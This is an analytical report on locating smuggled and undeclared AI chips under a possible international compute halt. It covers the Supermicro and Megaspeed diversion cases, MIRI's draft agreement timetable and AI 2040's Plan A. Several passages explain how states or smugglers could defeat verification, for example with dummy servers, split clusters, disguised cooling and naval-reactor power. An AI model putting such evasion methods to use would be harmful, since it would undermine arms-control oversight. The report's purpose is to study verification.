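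Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan, which sent them on to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. When Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of dummies, non-working copies of the missing servers. They set up some of the dummies again for a US Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed two of the men allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and then moving them onto the dummies.

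One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November. The third man is a fugitive. The servers reportedly went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro itself.

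An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers could have confirmed every entry in the buyer's records. To secure chips, the second level of monitoring, inspectors would have to switch on some of the machines and check the chips' identities electronically. They wouldn't need to test many. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, a random sample of ten would have about a 99.9% chance of including at least one. But the inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves and arrive with the equipment and authority to test it.

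### Megaspeed: 50,000 chips short

Megaspeed, which Alice Huang founded in 2023, rents out computing from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg's review of trade records found that by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed servers with the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The difference is about 50,000 chips, mostly Blackwells.

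A shortfall in the records doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chips. Some could have been in storage or waiting for installation, and Nvidia's catalogue could have missed a site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. For monitoring, the chips count as unlocated whether or not anyone smuggled them.

The investigation has been slow. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In June, American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Commerce and Justice departments published this timeline in November 2026, without announcing charges or identifying the chips at issue. By then the inquiry had lasted about two years, even though the company had a known address,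 its main supplier kept records, and the host government was helping.

Understaffing may cause part of the delay. Grunewald and Fist counted six American export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. At a congressional hearing in early 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove put the number of officers making such checks overseas at 11, according to the press report *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. Grunewald and Fist add that setting up a shell company takes a few days and a few thousand dollars, while exposing it can take years.

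An authority enforcing a compute halt would have far more people and stronger powers, but it would still have to match old import records to machines across several countries at once.

### What Beijing could find

Epoch's figure covers chips that American authorities can't locate. Chinese authorities may already know where many of them are, or could find out. Buying and selling the chips isn't a crime in China, so owners have had less reason to hide them from their own government than from the US government.

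Such owners can leave records of their chips in loan documents, as a Bloomberg report showed in November 2026. Two Chinese companies had listed Blackwell equipment in loan documents for a Shanghai data centre project linked to Alice Huang, according to a summary of the report in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). One company pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as collateral for a $14 million bank loan. The other borrowed $13.5 million from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the equipment.

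The rack's serial number led Bloomberg to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Gigabyte then matched the serial numbers to shipments it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, as Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji* reports. Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. So it could identify the first buyer once it had the serial number, but nothing in its records had shown a problem before then.

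Public purchasing leaves records too. C4ADS, an American non-profit, found restricted chips in the contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes, but it could trace only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that Chinese authorities often ignore such imports. But China officially discourages companies from buying American AI chips, so some owners may be hiding their chips from the Chinese government too.

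Epoch's median corresponds to about 470,000 chips, or nearly 60,000 servers if each holds the usual eight. The Chinese government could probably find most of the larger groups of chips using bank records, customs files and electricity data. If it found 90% of the capacity, 66,000 H100-equivalents would remain unlocated, about 0.3% of the world stock at the end of 2025. The 90% is an illustration, since nobody outside China knows how complete such a search would be.

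The gap would shrink for Washington only if Beijing also declared what it had found. Beijing would have reason to withhold a full list because it would expose Chinese companies and their suppliers to American prosecution, and because some of the buyers that C4ADS identified reportedly have ties to defence and intelligence. An agreement not to punish past smuggling would remove the risk of prosecution, but Beijing would still have reason to conceal any buyers with such ties.

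Even without China's cooperation, the US government could narrow down which chips may have been smuggled there. If every other country registered its Nvidia chips by serial number, the US could list the chips that Nvidia had sold but nobody had registered. That list would also include chips that had been scrapped, chips whose owners had neglected to register them, and chips smuggled to other countries. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The list would not show where the chips were, and Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit American investigations inside China.

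### The crackdown of November 2026

Pressure to act grew in November 2026, when scrutiny of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang drew press attention to Megaspeed. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Between those dates, the Commerce Department issued the new rule on remote access. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Before the rule, companies in Singapore and its neighbours could generally buy the chips without a licence.

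On the day of Huang's return, the department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American exports to them now need a licence, which the department will probably refuse, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One of the six is a unit of Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous". NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Malaysia will tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven. A few days later, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

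Singapore is separately investigating false declarations about servers. Its home affairs ministry complained in November that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro says it has been responsive. Disputes like this would also slow a wider search, since many of the relevant sales records belong to companies under another government's jurisdiction.

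These measures should reduce how many more chips go missing, but they do little to find those already in China. Smugglers can also change routes. C4ADS traced shipments through Vietnam and India, which the new licence requirement does not cover.

Legal sales may do more to keep the records complete, because a licensed chip has a named buyer from the start. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. That is almost twice Epoch's median estimate of the number smuggled in the two previous years, but Chinese companies seem to have ordered far fewer than the government was willing to approve.

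Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025. If smuggling continued through 2026 at the previous year's rate, the total would now be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of a world stock of 45 million. The crackdown came too late in the year to change that figure much.

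## A timetable from one day to two years: the MIRI proposal

A draft agreement from MIRI would give governments one day to find the world's largest AI chip clusters and two years to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. For comparison, American investigators spent about two years on the chips missing from a single company, Megaspeed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the draft in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with the timetable in Appendix D. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

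Scher and colleagues set targets for what authorities should have found by each date, but they don't estimate how many inspectors the search would need or what it would cost. The four authors, who all work at MIRI, say the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

### The training limits and the 16-chip line

The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, a model still near the state of the art in August 2025.

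Post-training, the further training of an existing model, would have a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The weights of many are free to download, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable, but states could still try to stop people from making large changes to them.

To enforce these limits, owners would have to keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared building under monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task. Two eight-chip H100 servers would stay within the limit, but a third in the same building would exceed it. An unmonitored cluster also could not have more memory than 16 H100s, because extra memory would help someone who spread a run over many small clusters.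 Ten H200s would exceed this memory cap even though they count as only ten H100-equivalents.

The threshold is 16 partly because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower threshold would affect more hobbyists and be harder to enforce, but Scher and colleagues accept that it might have to drop to 8.

Better algorithms would make the threshold less effective over time. The FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued through the two-year search, 16 chips at the end could do what took 144 at the start. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, but this would not undo the progress made since November 2025. At the same rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 could achieve what took 3 × 10^24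 a year earlier.

### From the largest clusters down

| Deadline | Clusters to find (H100-equivalents) | Main methods of domestic discovery | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | Owners' reports, sales records, satellite images, inspections | Most stay where they are, under monitoring |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | Owners' reports, sales records, interviews, inspections | They stay if the building can be secured |
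| Day 100 | Above 100 | Owners' reports, interviews, inspections, buy-backs, undercover police work | They move to monitored buildings |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | Owners' reports, buy-backs, undercover police work | They move to monitored buildings |

Owners of every cluster above 16 would have to start reporting on day 1, whatever the deadline for clusters of that size. On the same day, officials and foreign inspectors would go to the largest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, and aircraft would watch for suspicious activity.

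Over the following days, officials would compare the owners' reports with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They would also interview people who build and maintain data centres, including cooling technicians, who may know of sites missing from the records. Inspectors would then visit suspicious sites. A data centre is obvious from the inside because of its racks and cooling equipment.

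Scher and colleagues rate eleven search methods as very useful, somewhat useful or of no use for each size of cluster. Sales records fall from very useful to somewhat useful once clusters are as small as 100 chips, probably because small batches are easy to resell. For clusters of that size or smaller, governments would depend more on incentives and police work. They could buy the chips, or offer owners cheap electricity in a monitored building. They would also buy broken chips, so that nobody could repair them for a hidden cluster. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to find people building hidden clusters.

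A change to the chips' firmware, their built-in software, could make them report their location. Manufacturers would bundle it with security updates to encourage owners to install it. An owner with something to hide could refuse the update, so the MIRI proposal rates the method only somewhat useful, and only for clusters of about 100 chips or fewer.

### What a rival government could check

A separate table rates the same methods for international verification. Electricity use becomes very useful for finding sites with more than 10,000 chips, because foreign inspectors often lack the better tools that domestic authorities have, and states are more willing to share electricity data than other intelligence. Undercover operations are excluded because they would violate the other country's sovereignty. Informants go from somewhat useful to very useful for sites of every size, since they may be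 the only source inside a secret state project.

Scher and colleagues also rate sales records as very useful for international verification at every size, even though foreign inspectors would see only samples of them. They argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels. This argument is reasonable for Nvidia's chips but much weaker for Huawei's, because outsiders can't easily check Huawei's sales records.

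Both tables have the same deadlines, although American inspectors could not start testing a Chinese declaration until China had made it. The appendix text is more realistic than the tables because it describes international verification after day 100 as open-ended intelligence work.

If one state suspected another of hiding a site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. But the draft allows only 20 such inspections per country per year, and the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. The United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could veto an inspection in its own territory. A veto would look very suspicious, but the other side would still have no proof of what was at the site.

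### How soon a hidden cluster would reach the limits

The time a cluster needs to reach a limit is

time in seconds = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × useful FLOP per second for each).

An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of that, so each chip does about 10^15 useful FLOP per second. For 10,000 chips and the limit of 10^24 FLOP, the time is

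10^24 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^5 seconds, or about 1.2 days.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 731 days | Year 2 |

These times are short because the assumed speed is high. A more cautious assumption, 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed, would make each of them 2.5 times as long and give the authority more slack.

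For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadlines closely follow the time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP. If an authority met them, a cluster of exactly 1,000 chips that began a forbidden run on day 1 would come under monitoring just before the run passed the limit. Scher and colleagues say that large clusters come first because they can reach the limits soonest and are easiest to detect. They don't say that they calculated the deadlines from these times, and round numbers may explain much of the match. A cluster a tenth of the size needs ten times as long, so any schedule that multiplies the deadline by ten for each tenfold drop in size will match the training times if its first deadline does.

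The match also holds only for the smallest clusters in each stage. A cluster of 9,000 chips needs 1.3 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but the authority has until day 10 to find it. By then the cluster could have done 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly eight times the limit. A cluster of 900 chips, with a deadline of day 100, could exceed the limit by the same factor. To stop every such run in time, the authority would have to complete each stage by the previous stage's deadline, finding everything above 1,000 chips by day 1 and everything above 100 by day 10.

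An overrun of this size in the first weeks would probably do limited harm, since companies have already trained many models with more computing. A cluster that stayed hidden for years would be far more dangerous. Under this timetable, someone might still finish a forbidden run before the inspectors arrived.

The deadlines also don't fit the limit on post-training, which the tables leave out. That limit is 10^23 FLOP, which takes a tenth as long to reach as the main limit. Someone with a downloaded model and sixteen H100s, worth $500,000, could reach it in 73 days, and a cluster of that size would never have to be registered or monitored. The 16-chip threshold suits the ban on training new models much better than it suits the limit on post-training.

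### How many chips each stage would cover

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most chips early, even though most clusters would take much longer. They base this on a Pareto distribution, a curve that often describes things with a few very large members and a great many small ones, such as fortunes or cities. The number of clusters larger than a given size is proportional to

size^(−α).

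The exponent α determines how much more common small clusters are than large ones. If α is 1, there are ten times as many clusters above 100 chips as above 1,000, and each tenfold range of sizes contains the same number of chips. If α is lower, a larger share of the chips is in large clusters.

The MIRI proposal fits its curve to the dataset of Pilz and colleagues but doesn't give the exponent, so the following figures are illustrative. They assume that clusters range from 16 to 500,000 H100-equivalents and show the share of all chips, measured in H100-equivalents, that authorities would have found by each deadline.

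| Deadline | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (above 10,000) | 62% | 38% | 17% |
| Day 10 (above 1,000) | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| Day 100 (above 100) | 94% | 82% | 65% |
| Year 2 (above 16) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The claim that most chips come under monitoring early depends heavily on the exponent α. If α is 0.8, authorities would register most of the world's computing capacity on the first day, but if it is 1.2, they would not reach half until some time between day 10 and day 100.

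The Pilz dataset can't show how concentrated the world's chips are, because it covers only an estimated 10–20% of the performance of large clusters. Researchers who rely on public sources probably miss small clusters more often than large ones, which would make chips look more concentrated than they are. Omitting secret government clusters would bias the data the other way. Ownership is better evidence for concentration. Seven American companies own about 74% of world capacity and keep much of it in very large buildings, so the first column is probably the most accurate. But those companies also run many smaller sites near their customers, and nobody has published a full list.

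If α is 0.8 and the world has 45 million H100-equivalents, about 560 clusters have more than 10,000 each, 3,100 have between 1,000 and 10,000, 20,000 have between 100 and 1,000, and 78,000 have between 16 and 100. To meet the timetable, authorities worldwide would have to find about 350 clusters a day between day 1 and day 10, and then about 220 a day until day 100. The last stage, which covers the 78,000 smallest clusters, would take more than three-quarters of all the searches to find about 6% of the computing capacity.

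That 6% would still be nearly 3 million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so finding a high percentage of chips is not very reassuring when the total stock is this large. But the remaining chips would be scattered over tens of thousands of places and would be hard to use together.

### Finding data centres that nobody declares

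The first two stages depend on large clusters being hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size usually occupies a large building, has its own electrical substation and gives off enough heat to show up in infrared images.

The largest sites use as much electricity as a small city and need high-voltage transmission lines. Such lines are visible even in public satellite images of aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power. A government could bury its lines, but the digging would take a long time and would itself be visible from above. Inspectors might also have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a data centre.

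Below 10,000 chips, these methods quickly lose their value. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had them. Such a cluster needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. The world had around 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and more than 80% of all data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, so one more building would hardly stand out. Its cooling equipment might differ from that of an ordinary data centre, but Scher and Thiergart expect a state could disguise the difference fairly easily. A state could even power the cluster with naval reactors, which produce tens to hundreds of megawatts each. The United States has at least 100 such reactors.

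Newer chips make such a site even easier to hide. According to Scher and Thiergart, the computation a chip can do per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, so work that needed 6 megawatts in 2024 needs about 2.3 megawatts in 2026. Newer chips also take up less space. One rack of 72 Blackwell chips equals about 160 H100-equivalents, so seven racks would put a cluster above the 1,000 threshold and about 60 would put it above 10,000.

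Distributed training would also let a state split 100,000 chips into 20 clusters of 5,000. Scher and Thiergart think a state intent on cheating could afford this even if it cost 30% more than training at one site. On day 1 of the MIRI timetable, the deadline would not cover any of those clusters because they would be too small.

Scher helped to write both papers, and they largely agree on this point. The 2025 draft rates satellites as only somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000 and electricity data as of no use at that size. The day-10 deadline therefore depends almost entirely on paper records and people willing to talk. If the government is hiding the chips, other states have to rely on informants, samples of sales records and their own spies.

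The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also studied verification between states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images, searches for undeclared clusters and public information as supplements to other methods. They doubt that these could find a well-hidden site, such as one underwater, or a project spread over many small sites. But they point out that hiding a site requires involving more people. For example, only a few companies have built underwater data centres, and their employees could report the project.

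Three of the main methods they recommend depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary espionage. States could start all three at short notice because none needs new technology. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that a government could not easily keep potential whistleblowers away from the inspectors. Employees could also see some of their employer's declarations and report any false ones. MIRI's draft adds asylum for informants and their families.

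Baker and colleagues admit that it is unclear how well this would work, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. OpenAI listed 287 of its own staff as contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose each person who knows of a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 95% with 300 people and about 10% with ten. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

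Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A handful of people could run a cluster of 50 chips, so informants would be much less help in the last stage of MIRI's timetable. MIRI, however, gives informants the same rating for a cluster of 16 chips as for one of 100,000.

### What the deadlines assume

The deadlines in Appendix D assume that governments have prepared before the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues want governments to be monitoring the location of clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by then, especially those above 10,000. Governments would also have trained staff, prepared buildings to receive chips and stocked equipment such as tamper-proof cameras. On day 1 and day 10, inspectors would mostly be confirming and securing sites they already knew about. The appendix doesn't include an estimate of how long the preparation would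 take. A government that started with no records would need to add that time to every deadline.

The authors are more doubtful elsewhere in the same document. In their notes on Article V, which covers gathering chips into monitored buildings, they call sites of 100,000 chips easy to find and sites of 10,000 "likely also relatively easy". They describe the case of 1,000-chip sites as "unclear" and think the search could become quite difficult below 100 chips. An earlier version of the notes, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, contains the same doubts. A ten-day deadline seems hard to justify for a task of unclear feasibility, unless most of the work had been done in advance.

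The same notes include a slower alternative. States would have 10 days to declare and centralise all data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another 30 days for those above 10,000. A site of 90,000 chips would therefore have until day 40. If it kept training throughout, it could do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times what DeepSeek used for V3. The slower schedule would be safe only if authorities switched such sites off, or at least put inspectors in them, long before the deadline. That should be possible, because these sites are the easiest to find.

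The draft also contradicts itself about the end date. Article V would require each state to locate all its clusters above 16, and move them into declared buildings, within 120 days. Appendix D allows two years just to find the smallest clusters, so a state that kept to its timetable would break Article V. Scher and colleagues don't explain the difference. The 120 days may be the legal duty and the two years what they expect in practice, since owners who report honestly would have done so by day 100 and the rest of the time would be spent finding the others.

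### Registering chips and moving them

Moving a cluster takes much longer than registering it. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centres in days or weeks. Most of those sites could stay where they are and keep running existing models, with cameras, seals and inspectors added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move to buildings where a limited number of inspectors could monitor them all. The chips would still belong to their owners, who would use them over the internet, much as cloud customers do now.

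The buildings that receive the chips may not have enough power and cooling for them. With α at 0.8, clusters below 1,000 hold about 19% of the world's computing capacity, or more than 8 million H100-equivalents. At the H100's 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would need about 10 gigawatts, the output of roughly ten large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less, and authorities could keep many switched off in storage until there was capacity to run them. Even so, 100 days is far too short to build that much new power and cooling.

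Moving chips also gives people a chance to steal them. The draft would require 14 days' notice of any transfer, and international inspectors would accompany large transfers. A chip reported as broken would still count as working until officials certified its destruction.

Buying the chips would avoid some disputes with owners but would be expensive. In the same illustration, clusters of 16 to 100 hold nearly 3 million H100-equivalents. These would cost about $90 billion at the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, although many would be older chips worth much less. The US government could take chips from owners who refused to cooperate, but the Constitution would require it to pay them fair compensation.

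Once the chips were in known buildings, other states could also disable them more easily if the host country broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because it would discourage cheating. The risk of losing them would also give a government that distrusts its rivals a reason to keep some of its chips elsewhere.

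## Tracking nearly all chips under a US-China deal: AI 2040's Plan A

The second of the two published plans, *AI 2040*, would track nearly all the world's AI chips and keep them running. It comes from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of a disastrous race between the United States and China. MIRI's draft would ban large new training runs, whereas *AI 2040* would let AI advance under a limit that both governments raise together. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, from 2030 to 2040.

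Plan A came out on 9 July 2026 and runs to 90 pages, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*. It tells a story year by year, with more than a dozen supplements on how each part would work, and its authors call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. The US government makes only good decisions, while China behaves as the authors think it really would, which includes cheating when that is to its advantage. Plan A's estimate of how many chips the two governments could track therefore assumes a competent search and a rival determined to defeat it.

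### From new chips to audited sites

The blogger Scott Alexander describes the sequence in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He is not a neutral source, because he wrote some of the scenario's text and has recommended grants to groups developing the verification technology.

The two governments would begin with new chips. The companies that design and make them are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both sides would check that they did.

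The governments would then look for the chips already sold. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and officials would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. With those records, each side could estimate the other's hidden chips by subtracting those in declared sites and those proven destroyed from the number made. American auditors could count Huawei's new production but would have to trust Chinese paperwork for earlier years.

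Once the governments had accounted for almost all the chips, each would gather its chips in licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other could inspect. Alexander describes this as moving the chips, though the largest data centres could presumably get a licence without moving theirs.

Checks on what the chips are doing come last. Alexander reports that the plan's verification supplement relies on technology that would take one to two years to prepare. He doesn't say whether that means a working prototype or enough equipment for every site. Development was at an early stage in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which copies a cluster's network traffic and re-runs some of its computations to see whether the results match. The pilot uses one rack of Nvidia H200s, probably a few dozen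 chips. Two years seems plausible for producing a proven design but optimistic for installing it in every large data centre in two rival countries.

The scenario leaves some spare time for this. The US government does not seriously consider the deal until 2028 or 2029, and the infrastructure is in place in 2030. The deal also begins with a temporary full shutdown, as a reader noted in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Inspectors would not need the new technology until the chips were turned back on.

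Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either government halt their work at any time. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander concedes that this software might not be ready in time and that the governments might need cruder kill switches until it is. Plan A would therefore register and secure the chips at the start and verify their use from about 2030, but it has no firm date for controlling them remotely.

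Plan A is less clear about what would happen after an auditor found something wrong. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but contains no procedures for making decisions.

### What the 98.5% refers to

Alexander writes that the authors think they could track down 98.5% of existing chips. He later writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in audited sites. The second claim is much stronger, because China has only about a tenth of the world's computing capacity. Hidden chips equal to 1.5% of the world's capacity would be about 15% of China's.

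He credits the figure to the plan's supplement on covert projects, which measures hidden chips as a share of the world's capacity. The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. Under those assumptions, it estimates that China could hold back between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, which normally leaves a 10% chance that the true share is higher than 1.4%.

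Alexander doesn't show how he arrived at 98.5%, but it is probably the top of this interval, rounded. If so, it is a fairly cautious estimate for the world as a whole. The interval comes from a model of how a search and an attempt to evade it might go, rather than from measurement. The team calls the result a best guess and says its members had different intuitions about it.

The number of hidden chips depends on how many chips exist worldwide when the deal begins. The AI Futures Project assumes 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. That is somewhat below the recent trend, since growth of 2.5-fold a year from late 2026 would give about 300 million.

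| Hidden share | H100-equivalents if the deal began in late 2026 (stock of 45 million) | H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 in the scenario (stock of 200 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.4% of world capacity | 45,000 to 630,000 | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| 1.5% of world capacity | 675,000 | 3 million |
| 1.5% of China's capacity, if China has a tenth of the world's | 68,000 | 300,000 |

At the top of the supplement's interval, China would be hiding 2.8 million of its roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The United States could then be confident that it had tracked about 86% of China's capacity, and Alexander's statement about China's chips would be wrong.

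Smuggling would make even the worldwide figure of 1.4% hard to reach today. By Epoch AI's median estimate, extrapolated to late 2026, smuggled chips in China amount to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of the world stock. If a deal were signed now, American officials would have to find almost half of these chips, or persuade Beijing to declare them, to get down to 1.4%, even if China had hidden no others.

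By the start of 2029, the same 1.1 million chips would be only 0.55% of the scenario's world stock, even though nobody would have found any of them. Plan A's high tracking share thus depends partly on the legal stock growing much faster than the hidden one. This growth helps if the danger depends on how a covert project compares with legal ones, but not if it depends on what a million chips can do on their own.

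### How large a hidden project could be

AI 2040's median estimate when it came out was that China could divert about 1.5 million H100-equivalents to a covert project, or 0.75% of the assumed world stock. This figure doesn't allow for the chance that the United States detects the project. The branch of the scenario in which China runs a covert project uses a smaller number, about 500,000.

Even 500,000 chips would be hard to conceal in one place. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably hide 5,000 chips at a single site. At that rate, 500,000 would take a hundred sites, or about 40 with the more efficient chips of 2026, and staff at any of them could reveal the project.

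Alexander reports that a project with the untracked 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. In the scenario's covert branch, superintelligence arrives around 2044. A reader found it baffling that a secret project would need fourteen years, because the scenario also has an open race reaching superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the pause.

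The AI Futures Project replied that computing capacity is a key driver of progress and the covert project would have very little. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research and development, and the covert project's 500,000 would equal 0.5% of that half.

If progress were simply proportional to computing capacity, one year's work would take 200 years. The scenario's fourteen years suggest a much weaker relation, roughly

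time needed ≈ √(research computing in an open race ÷ covert computing) = √200 ≈ 14 years.

This rule is a crude reconstruction, since AI 2040's own model has more parts, including what the project learns from others. But it shows that the result depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. The rule gives about eight years with AI 2040's median of 1.5 million hidden chips, and less than six with 3 million (1.5% of the scenario's world stock). In either case, a project that began in 2030 would finish before 2040. The claim of more than a decade looks much safer for the project in the story than for the largest one AI 2040 considers possible.

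A long project would also give investigators more time to find it. If they had a 10% chance of finding it each year, independently of earlier years, the project would have a 43% chance of staying hidden for eight years and a 23% chance for fourteen. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States would very likely detect a project of 500,000, though it is less sure of this than of its forecast that lie detectors and better verification will have ruled out such a project by 2040.

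The covert project could also catch up by using other people's research, because Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, although not their models' weights. Plan A aims for progress to come mainly from adding chips, since a covert project can copy ideas but not data centres. It expects compulsory publication to make companies invest less in research, because competitors would get the results for free. Co-author Romeo Dean reportedly accepted in a podcast that most of the slowdown in research would have to come from regulation. If regulators failed to slow research, the covert project would need less time to catch up, however well the two governments had tracked the chips.

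### Keeping the chips or destroying them

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, some readers preferred destroying chips to tracking them. One proposed that China, the United States and its allies destroy a large share of existing AI chips and the factories that make them, along with the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and the equipment for building those machines. The reader expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, which would make a collapse of the agreement much less dangerous. If Plan A collapsed, both governments would have more chips than when they signed it and could use them for forbidden research almost immediately.

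The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, and that it would be a version of Plan S, a long shutdown that the scenario sketches as an alternative. But it worried that a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips might gain a large advantage if everyone else had destroyed theirs, whereas it would gain little over rivals with hundreds of millions. By 2040 the covert project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times better and be a few years from fully automating AI research, while official talks on restarting AI development dragged on.

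The reader thought Plan A was more exposed to covert projects, because someone who secretly built a smarter AI could connect it to a few per cent of the legal chips and to an economy already full of robots and drones. Without those, the AI's owners would first have to build factories, which other states would probably notice and bomb. The reader put the chance of spies uncovering a covert project at over 70% and doubted that either government would take the risk. Another participant disagreed, because each government could still gain power by secretly building a stronger AI than the agreement allowed.

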